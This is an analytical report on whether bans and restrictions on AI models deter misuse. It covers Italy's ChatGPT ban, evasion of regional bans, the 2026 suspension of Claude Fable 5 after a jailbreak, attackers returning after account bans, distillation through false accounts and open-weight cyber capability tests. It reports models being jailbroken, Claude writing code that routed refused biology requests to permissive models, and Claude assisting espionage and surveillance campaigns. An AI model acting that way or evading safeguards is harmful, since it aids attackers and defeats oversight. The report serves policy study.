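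The clearest result was for releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4 per cent published a release on any given day. From the Monday and Tuesday before the ban to the Monday and Tuesday after it, that share rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France and fell by about 1.0 point in Italy. The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 1.2 points, which is half of the 2.4 per cent, and Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that output had dropped by around 50 per cent for two business days.

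That description is too broad. Neither the total activity of the same users nor releases by users who listed no organisation measurably changed. The sample contained only about 960 Italians who listed an organisation, of whom about 23 would have published a release on a typical day. The headline result therefore reflects roughly a dozen fewer people publishing releases each day, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to nine tenths. There was no clear effect over the next three working days.

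Italians looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 52 points above their expected level on a 100-point scale. One type of connection to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about a tenth over the week, though ordinary connections barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky inferred that programmers lost two days finding a workaround. This is plausible, but the data don't show that the people who stopped publishing releases were the ones who searched for VPNs.

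A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the first analysis with one of over 36,000 users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. Experienced developers showed no systematic change in overall output, though they may have closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests that others file). Less experienced developers became about 10 per cent more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

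So the ban may have helped novices. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was giving novices code with errors they were slow to notice. They cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. Models have improved so much since 2023 that this explanation would be a poor guide to the effects of a ban today.

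The third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It followed 88,022 open-source developers over 16 weeks and found that Italian developers' output, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban. Among novices it fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. Italian developers also took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for that is weaker.

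| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Two working days before and after | Four working days before and after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main measure | Whether a user published a release that day | Whether a user did productive work that day | Amount of work per week |
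| Overall result | Releases down by half among users with an organisation | No clear change | Down 6.4% |
| Newer users | No clear change | Up about 10% for two days | Down 15.2% |
| Longer-standing users | Releases down | No systematic change | No clear change |

### Why the Italian studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. A programmer can delay a release for two days and still write as much code as usual, so the first study could find a sharp fall in releases and no change in total activity. The two later studies also defined inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted as inexperienced everyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, about half their sample, while Bonabi's team counted only the newest quarter of theirs.

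Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates show one of the largest falls, 7.9 per cent, in the first week of the ban, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. This weakens Bonabi and colleagues' argument that four days is too short to see the effects of a ban because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing. Counting work differently doesn't explain the conflict either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they counted actions instead of active days. The two teams used different comparison countries and different ways of matching Italians with foreigners, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the gap.

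The loss also did not fade steadily as people found workarounds. Bonabi's team estimated falls of 7.9, 2.9, 0.7 and 7.4 per cent in the four weeks of the ban, but only the first and last were statistically significant. To check whether VPNs had distorted their results, they looked at the first week alone, assuming that few people would have started using VPNs so soon. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs peaked that week.

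The teams disagree about which substitutes Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible during the ban. According to Bonabi and colleagues, neither had yet launched in Europe. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, was certainly available. Bonabi's team reasoned that if people had switched to Copilot, output would have fallen less in the programming languages it supported. Output fell 5.2 per cent in those languages and 8.5 per cent in others, which is consistent with switching, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

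These averages all include people who had never used ChatGPT and people who kept using it through a workaround, so the effect on those who lost access was probably larger.

In the first study, releases fell among users affiliated with an organisation but not measurably among those without an affiliation. The selection argument predicts this, since an employee has more to lose from breaking a rule than a hobbyist does. Kreitmeir and Raschky later pointed out that many organisations also forbid VPNs on their devices and networks. However, chance could explain the difference between the two groups, so the result is at best a hint that organisations comply while individuals find workarounds.

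### Scientists in countries without access

OpenAI bars ChatGPT from several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Early on, opening an account required an IP address and a phone number in a permitted country. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether these restrictions kept scientists from using ChatGPT.

They could not see who had an account, so they looked for signs of ChatGPT in the writing. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The team took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. The classifier averages the probabilities from four statistical methods and labels an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average is above one half. They then ran it on preprints (papers posted online before journal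 review) in biology, medicine, computing and related fields.

By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries with legal access. After allowing for subject and month, use in countries without access was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher in the collection covering computing, mathematics and physics. The gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public at the end of August.

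False alarms are the classifier's easier error to check, because nobody could have used ChatGPT before its launch. Among papers from before the launch, it wrongly flagged about 2 per cent in biology and medicine, at nearly the same rate in both groups of countries. In the other collection, it wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent from countries with access and 2.8 per cent from those without, which would make the gap between the two groups look smaller. The classifier also outperformed two commercial detectors, including on 70 published papers whose authors had declared using AI.

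Liang (2025) used a different technique, estimating the share of AI-modified text across a body of papers from shifts in word frequency. The estimates were highest for computer science, at up to 22 per cent, and reached only 9 per cent for mathematics. Bao's team also found more use in computer science than in mathematics, which suggests that both methods detect real AI use.

Undetected use is harder to rule out. If scientists with legal access used ChatGPT mainly for other jobs, such as writing code, and scientists without legal access used it mainly to polish their English, a study of abstracts would exaggerate use in the blocked countries relative to the others. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

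A bigger difficulty is that use depends on demand as well as access. Chinese scientists have strong reasons to want help with English, so they might have used ChatGPT even more if OpenAI had allowed it. To test this, the team compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still 2.2 points higher where ChatGPT was barred. The check is reasonable, but over 80 per cent of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so the result mostly reflects China, which may differ from its neighbours in other ways.

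The study also can't rule out a short delay. In roughly the first two months after ChatGPT's launch, use in the blocked countries was no higher than elsewhere, and in computing and related fields it may have been about 2 points lower. Few scientists anywhere were using ChatGPT by then, so a delay of several weeks would have been hard to detect.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science. They attribute this to a market in workarounds, including approved accounts, that grew quickly. In terms of the selection argument, the burden of evasion, e, had become small. OpenAI announced stronger blocking in 2024, after the study period.

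Their findings pose problems for both sides of the argument over access. They show that a weakly enforced ban can fail to keep people out, as critics say. But the people who got around it were scientists, not criminals, which adds to the evidence from Gartner's survey that respectable users don't always obey. Polishing an abstract is also a small, harmless-looking request, whereas searching large programs for flaws takes far more use of a model over a longer period, which gives a provider more chances to notice it.

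### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day it gave Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for every foreign national, in any country, including the company's own employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check nationality, so it shut out everyone. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

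*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get past their safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, produce a proof of concept.

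Because of this over-compliance, a ransomware gang and a hospital lost Fable 5 on the same evening, whether or not they would have obeyed a ban. The episode can therefore show only how well people managed with alternatives, not who complies when a ban depends on their cooperation.

The balance was different for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had given it only to defenders it had approved. Withdrawing it could have hindered an attacker only if someone had stolen or abused a partner's access. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that institutions in about 15 countries had gained access to a Mythos model through Glasswing. Partners outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5 after American partners got it back. They could presumably return to an older version in the meantime, since the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

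The return of 26 June also suggests that a narrower response was possible with more time. Approving a list of organisations is much easier than checking the nationality of millions of individuals. An order that gave a few days' notice, or started with organisations, might have spared some American defenders.

### The open letter and the retest

Two days after the order, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, published an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security. The signatories described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the reported jailbreak only allowed people to review code for security problems, that other models could do the same, and that Chinese open-weight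 models were only months behind the best American ones.

Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". That is a fair objection to a ban that people can evade, but it fits this case poorly because nobody could use the suspended models.

The letter also had critics in the profession. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, said its statements contradicted each other. He noted that most defenders would lack access to Mythos's abilities even without the order, because Glasswing was so exclusive. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat.

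Ordinary defenders had limited access to lose, as Korman's point about exclusivity implies. They had only ever had Fable, whose filters already blocked many requests to find vulnerabilities. For a town council's IT office, three days of Fable 5 would mainly have meant better help with general programming. If other models could do the same security work, as the letter argued, defenders lost little help with security either.

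Anthropic tested the claim about other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it named, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the proof of concept.

This is strong evidence against the stated reason for the order, because people could already download Kimi K2.7 and no government could recall it. On these tasks, the quality of the substitute, s, was close to 1 for both attackers and defenders. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the evidence has other limits. The company had described the flaws as minor and previously known, and a model may find a known flaw more easily if its training data included a description of it. Matching Fable 5 on a few such flaws is also very different from matching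 Mythos 5, which Anthropic called more effective at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

The classifier that Anthropic added to get the order lifted blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic did not say how many additional harmless coding requests it blocks. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in the retest, so the classifier probably did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. The extra blocking continued after the 18-day suspension ended, and it mainly affected people doing ordinary work.

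### Where users went

While Fable 5 was offline, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, an open-weight model aimed at programmers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a detailed blog post on the suspension, argues that GLM took Anthropic's customers. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach hundreds of models, and measures the share of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

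The second GLM row below is recalculated from the post's daily figures, assuming that traffic on 21 June, which the post omits, was the same as on 20 June.

| Share of OpenRouter tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| GLM, as published | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| GLM, recalculated | 1.8% | 1.3% | about 8% | 7.2% |
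| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| All tokens, in trillions | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

In early June an older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day (0.44 trillion a week, or 1.8 per cent of the total), so the claim that GLM rose from zero is wrong. The published shares match the traffic of GLM-5.2 alone. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing site, puts Z.ai's share of OpenRouter's tokens at 5.6 per cent in its second-quarter report. If that is right, much of June's rise may have been a recovery. The published totals are also questionable, because the eight companies listed in the post account for 99.8 per cent of the first week's tokens, which leaves almost no room for GLM-5.1 or other companies. The shares are therefore useful for tracking rough changes but not exact levels.

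Anthropic's losses also look smaller when measured from the week before Fable 5's release. Its share fell by 1.5 points from that week, compared with 3.1 points from the week of the release. Because the whole market grew, Anthropic handled more tokens in the last week of June (about 5.6 trillion) than in the week before the release (about 4.6 trillion).

The daily figures help to separate the effect of the suspension from that of the launch. OpenRouter's *GLM 5.2* (2026) dates the model's release on its platform to 16 June, four days after the order. In the three days between, when neither Fable 5 nor GLM-5.2 was available, GLM traffic was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, below its earlier average. It rose to 262 billion on 16 June and 600 billion the next day. The comparison is imperfect because two of those three days fell on a weekend, but developers who lost Fable 5 did not immediately move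 in large numbers to the existing GLM model. Most of them probably moved first to something else, perhaps an older Claude model, which would leave Anthropic's share unchanged.

People also had a financial reason to try GLM-5.2, which cost about a tenth as much per token as Fable 5. Gordon reports a similar gap for another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. The saving per task can be smaller if the cheaper model uses more tokens. In one comparison cited in the blog post, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

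Chinese open-weight developers had also begun gaining share long before June. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) shows them going from almost none to more than half of the tokens it tracked over the year to April 2026. In the week Fable 5 appeared, the four most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese. Codesota adds that counting tokens understates the expensive suppliers, whose tokens can cost 10 to 30 times as much.

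It is unclear how much of GLM's growth the suspension explains, beyond the effects of the launch, the price and the trend. The suspension may have drawn attention to GLM-5.2, since Z.ai advertised the model as one that nobody could take away. But everyone lost Fable 5 at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, whereas Italy could be compared with France. Comparing GLM-5.2's first two weeks with those of earlier GLM models, which launched when no rival was offline, would be a better test than comparing one week in June with the next.

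OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, because they don't have to sign a new contract. In that respect they are probably more like a criminal group than a bank that has to approve each replacement model, but token counts don't show who sent the requests or what they were for.

### Attacks during the suspension

Neither Anthropic's account of the 18 days nor the reporting by SC Media, Bove or Gordon includes figures on attacks. The usage data show that developers changed models, but not whether any intruder gave up, slowed down or carried on as before.

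Even a good count of attacks would have been hard to interpret. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few attackers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, so there was no known harm for the suspension to reduce. Attackers may also take weeks to use a newly found flaw to break in, so any effect could have appeared after Fable 5 was back. The withdrawal of a model that attackers had used for months would be more informative, if investigators tracked the same groups before and after.

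## What attackers are observed to do after a ban

Bans on individual accounts reveal more about attackers than the suspension of Fable 5 did, because providers have usually studied the people they ban and can sometimes recognise them when they return. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on misuse of their own models. Research on cybercrime forums adds the attackers' perspective.

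### After the accounts close

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and attributed it to a group that probably worked for the Chinese state. The group posed as a security company doing defensive tests, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, reports that over ten days Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts it identified, notified the organisations affected and worked with the authorities.

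Anthropic made the case public that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations that the company had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The later report did not say whether the banned group had returned. It did say that, despite the ban, a similar way of working had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone could download software that reproduced much of it.

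In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts associated with a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Investigators found the platform after Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Civilian scientists appeared to be behind the project, but a military institute was to host it. Anthropic also worked with partners to take down the networks behind the accounts, and alerted governments and other AI companies.

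The operator returned within days of the ban and was developing the platform again under new identities within weeks. It changed the software so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm, and their work continued. The filter had a more lasting effect than the ban because it forced the most sensitive requests onto other models, though nobody has published how well those models answered them.

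In other cases, attackers no longer needed the model by the time they lost it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local computers with a local AI model, so closing the account stopped further design work but not the surveillance. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons had also built simulation software that works without Claude. The group's one known rocket test appears to have failed.

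OpenAI has also caught banned users returning. The June 2025 edition of its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* classed an influence operation called STORM-2035 as "recidivist". The October 2025 edition described the return of a probably Russian operation, which used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. By then OpenAI was increasingly finding that the people it banned used several models. These people still have other tools after losing an account, like the criminals who had other software when police took down Cobalt Strike servers.

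Some attackers use access stolen from a legitimate customer. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used one victim's access for about three weeks. A provider that shuts off such an account judges the activity correctly but also cuts off a law-abiding customer.

There is also evidence that a determined attacker with some skill can be kept from an unreleased model, though not from released ones. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, including attacks on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. According to Anthropic, every attempt failed, but the criminal did obtain other companies' access to models already on sale.

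### Evading the bans on use from China

Anthropic bars use of Claude from China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The largest known evasion of that ban was for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude through false accounts. By September, Anthropic had accused seven, including those three.

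The table combines the two accounts. The account numbers do not always cover the same period as the exchanges.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Up to February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
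| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days, June–July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not reported |

Exposure in February did not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot. Together they account for about 35 million of the later exchanges, more than twice the earlier total for all three companies. The figures don't prove that evasion grew, because they cover different periods and Anthropic was getting better at detecting it.

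When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the company quickly moved its traffic to the second. The speed of detection matters more than the number of bans, because an account that stays open for a week can do a great deal. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba's accounts averaged roughly 850 exchanges each per day, while the accounts in the February case averaged about 670 each in total.

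Anthropic competes with all the companies in its September report, which includes no reply from any of them. Outsiders can't check the evidence for its attributions. OpenAI has seen similar activity, which makes Anthropic's general account more credible. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt, under way by early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that the attempt involved more than 15,000 accounts.

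Z.ai's experience suggests that safeguards can be harder to get past than regional bans. The company kept its access to Claude throughout its effort to copy the computer-security skills of leading American models. It started with Fable but gave up on it because Fable's filters spoiled the results. Its staff then chose an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker.

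These companies are commercial rivals, not attackers, but they show what an organisation with money and engineers can do after a ban. Several also publish open-weight models, so capabilities copied from a hosted model can reach people who could never have run thousands of false accounts. Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Capability tests are needed to measure how close such copies come to the original.

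The regional ban also affects people with ordinary purposes, as the study of ChatGPT use by scientists in blocked countries suggested. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Account bans and regional bans, the weakest kind of restriction, have mostly caused only short delays for well-resourced users. Strong filters and the withholding of unreleased models have done more to impede them.

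### What cybercrime forums show

Low-resource attackers rarely appear in providers' reports, which feature the most notable cases. They are easier to find on public cybercrime forums. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts. They selected 97,895 threads that contained AI-related words and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these in detail, and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

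Forum members talked about AI a lot but used it little for hacking. The sample consisted of threads chosen for their AI-related words, although some of the words, such as "model", were so general that many threads had little to do with AI. An AI classifier labelled 2,603 threads, or 2.7 per cent, as being about coding or hacking with AI, but about a fifth of those were irrelevant, which leaves roughly 2 per cent of the sample. The heaviest users ran spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. People who could already program saved time on routine code. Novices got little from AI because the forums already offered ready-made attack scripts that were easier to use.

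Safeguards frustrated many members, who early on shared ways to get around them in mainstream chatbots. After late 2024 such methods became hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Some members moved to open-weight models they could run themselves, but found them slower and much less useful. Others had hoped for chatbots built for crime. The apparent makers of one well-known example admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and interest in such products faded from early 2024. An earlier study of 160 threads, which Hughes and his co-authors summarise, also found very little successful use of such chatbots.

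Account bans seem to have been less of an obstacle than safeguards. Members bought and sold accounts and asked for help to return after a ban, as they had long done with social media. But Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in fraudulent offers of access to Claude in the first half of 2026. Anthropic describes one seller, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, that secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' passwords. A banned novice may therefore pay for a replacement that doesn't work and get robbed as well, which makes evading a ban harder.

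The researchers extended their sample to July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. By then, forum members had widely adopted Claude for general programming. Beginners still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful, and attempts to get past safeguards had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards, even when people can get round them, add enough cost and trouble to limit misuse on a large scale, but "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

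For low-resource attackers, this contradicts the claim that restrictions affect only the law-abiding. It also weakens the rival view, which depends on AI giving novices the abilities of experts. If a free script serves a novice as well as a chatbot does, taking the chatbot away prevents little harm. In the illustrative model, these attackers already have a good substitute, s, that isn't an AI model.

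Anthropic's account is more alarming. It writes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", and cites a French-speaking activist who worked alone in the spring of 2026 and targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations. The activist broke into at least 14 of them and built a search engine for exposing political opponents' personal data.

The two findings are compatible because Anthropic selected notable cases, while the forum study covers what ordinary members discuss in public. AI may be helping a few individuals enormously and most hardly at all. The activist also doesn't fit neatly into either group of attackers, because he or she was persistent but had no institution or large budget. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the ability to organise AI to carry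 out a whole operation separated high-risk from low-risk users, and that technical skill no longer did. If that is right, a restriction that generally stops unskilled people may miss those who are good at directing AI agents.

### The people nobody counts

A provider sees the same thing, a closed account with no further activity, whether a banned attacker gives up, moves to another company's model or returns unrecognised. Suppose a provider bans 100 attackers and later recognises 15 who have returned. The number who returned could be anything from 15 to 100, and the provider can't tell how many of the other 85 stopped. These numbers are invented because neither company publishes real ones.

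The reports leave out attackers who return undetected, which makes bans look more effective than they are. They also leave out attackers who quit, because there would be little to report, and this makes persistence look more common than it may be. The 832 banned accounts have the same limitation, since they include only those that Anthropic's automated checks or investigators caught.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Hughes and colleagues note that AI companies and security firms generally keep the underlying data private, and that firms selling security have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. An AI company also has an incentive to show that its safeguards work. For example, Anthropic reports finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, but Fable was available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and misuse may have gone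 undetected.

The forums have different gaps. Anyone can join them, so they reveal little about closed groups or state agencies, and successful criminals may keep quiet. Some communities may have moved to private chat services. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would probably have produced a visible trade in tools and guides, as earlier innovations did. That argument is reasonable for techniques that people can sell, but weaker for those that are more profitable to keep secret.

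Providers can fill some of the gaps by sharing information. OpenAI told Anthropic about returning users on its platform, and the tip led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. Neither company could have followed the activity across both services alone. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a scam network in Cambodia and blocked it from registering new accounts, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. If providers published how often and for how long such blocked users tried to return, outsiders could at least estimate how many gave up. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices that sellers charge for AI images that mainstream models refuse to make, since a rising price would suggest that safeguards were working.

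### Watching attackers or stopping them

Attackers reveal a great deal to hosted models. Iranian propagandists who had hidden their location from Anthropic repeatedly told Claude their institutions and roles. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence campaign whose operators had ChatGPT polish internal work reports that disclosed their precautions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who set out tactics against critics of China, after which investigators found matching activity online.

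A provider may also see an operation earlier than anyone else. Social media companies usually notice a network of fake accounts only after it starts posting, but an AI company may see someone planning it. Anthropic argues that providers are learning things about threats that even governments don't know. Hughes and colleagues similarly describe chatbots as a place where police could observe offenders.

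A ban can reduce how much of a user's activity an AI company sees. After the ban on the virologists' platform, Anthropic could still see some of its operator's activity, because the operator kept using Claude to write software. But the sensitive biology requests went to other models, so Anthropic could no longer see the requests that worried it most.

However, a provider that watches an attacker may learn a lot without preventing any harm. ShinyHunters affiliates took only hours to go from first entering one software company's systems to stealing its data in bulk, and a ten-day investigation is far too slow to stop that. Monitoring also fails when misuse goes unnoticed. Anthropic admits that in one Chinese surveillance operation, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Until someone noticed, hosted access helped the user but not the authorities.

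Others besides AI companies can observe attackers. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of a technique, used against hotel guests, that Anthropic later linked to a Russian espionage group. Victims' networks, internet companies and police informants can provide evidence after an AI provider has closed an account.

The threat reports describe only the misuse that the companies stopped, so they can't show whether any provider's monitoring passes the illustrative model's 40 per cent threshold for leaving low-resource attackers on a monitored service. That would also require knowing the total amount of misuse.

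In practice, providers investigate for a time, then ban the accounts and pass what they have learned to other companies and the authorities. The loss of visibility is a fairly weak objection to banning a known attacker, because the provider has already recorded the attacker's methods and can look for them again. It is a stronger objection to withdrawing a model from everyone, because the provider can then no longer observe attackers it has not yet identified.

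## Tests of how soon a substitute arrives

Withdrawing a model denies an attacker only what the next best tool cannot do, and only until a better substitute appears. For many low-resource attackers, the next best tool is an old attack script. Someone who wants a model to plan and carry out a break-in would most likely turn to an open-weight model, which no provider can withdraw. How long a withdrawal can work therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

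In the newest measurement, a substitute arrived after about five months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro attacks simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which came out on 9 June. Kimi's weights were published on 4 November, 148 days later, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The lag is about four and a half months if counted to Kimi's launch in October, but until November attackers could use it only as a hosted model.

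### The December test

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests in which AISI gave both models the same tools and switched off Mythos 5's safeguards. In one test, the models started inside a small company's simulated network, which had antivirus software on every machine. Kimi completed all 23 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. In a harder version that started outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never got past step 21. Ten attempts are too few to show that Kimi is better, but the results suggest that the models are roughly equal.

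Each successful run by Kimi cost about $42. If failed attempts cost as much, a success on the first network would cost about $140 on average. Zhuo and colleagues worried that an attacker could afford to try many targets at that price.

Kimi refused none of the tasks. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model could still match Mythos 5 on these networks, perhaps because general programming skill carries over to hacking.

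Neither model broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, in 12 attempts each. The network's designers had not built in a way to breach it and knew of none. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke in on every completed run. So withdrawing Mythos 5 in December would have denied attackers little of what these tests measure, but withdrawing GPT-6 Astra would have denied them an ability that no tested open-weight model had.

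### The July measurements

AISI first published such a comparison in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 practitioners and eight experts. Each model had five attempts at each task.

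AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without human help. The main simulated network, The Last Ones, had about 20 machines. The attack on it had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI averaged ten runs for most models.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Match on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
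| Match on the 32-step network | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full network run | $46 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85) | $1.19 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85) |
| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

AISI summarised the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The ranges overlap slightly, and the older one comes from internal tests, so it is uncertain how much the lag has narrowed.

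These substitutes are cheaper per attempt, which weakens the argument that losing the best model would make poorly paid attacks unprofitable. However, DeepSeek, at $1.19 per attempt, didn't get as far through the network. The costs are also estimates from advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers.

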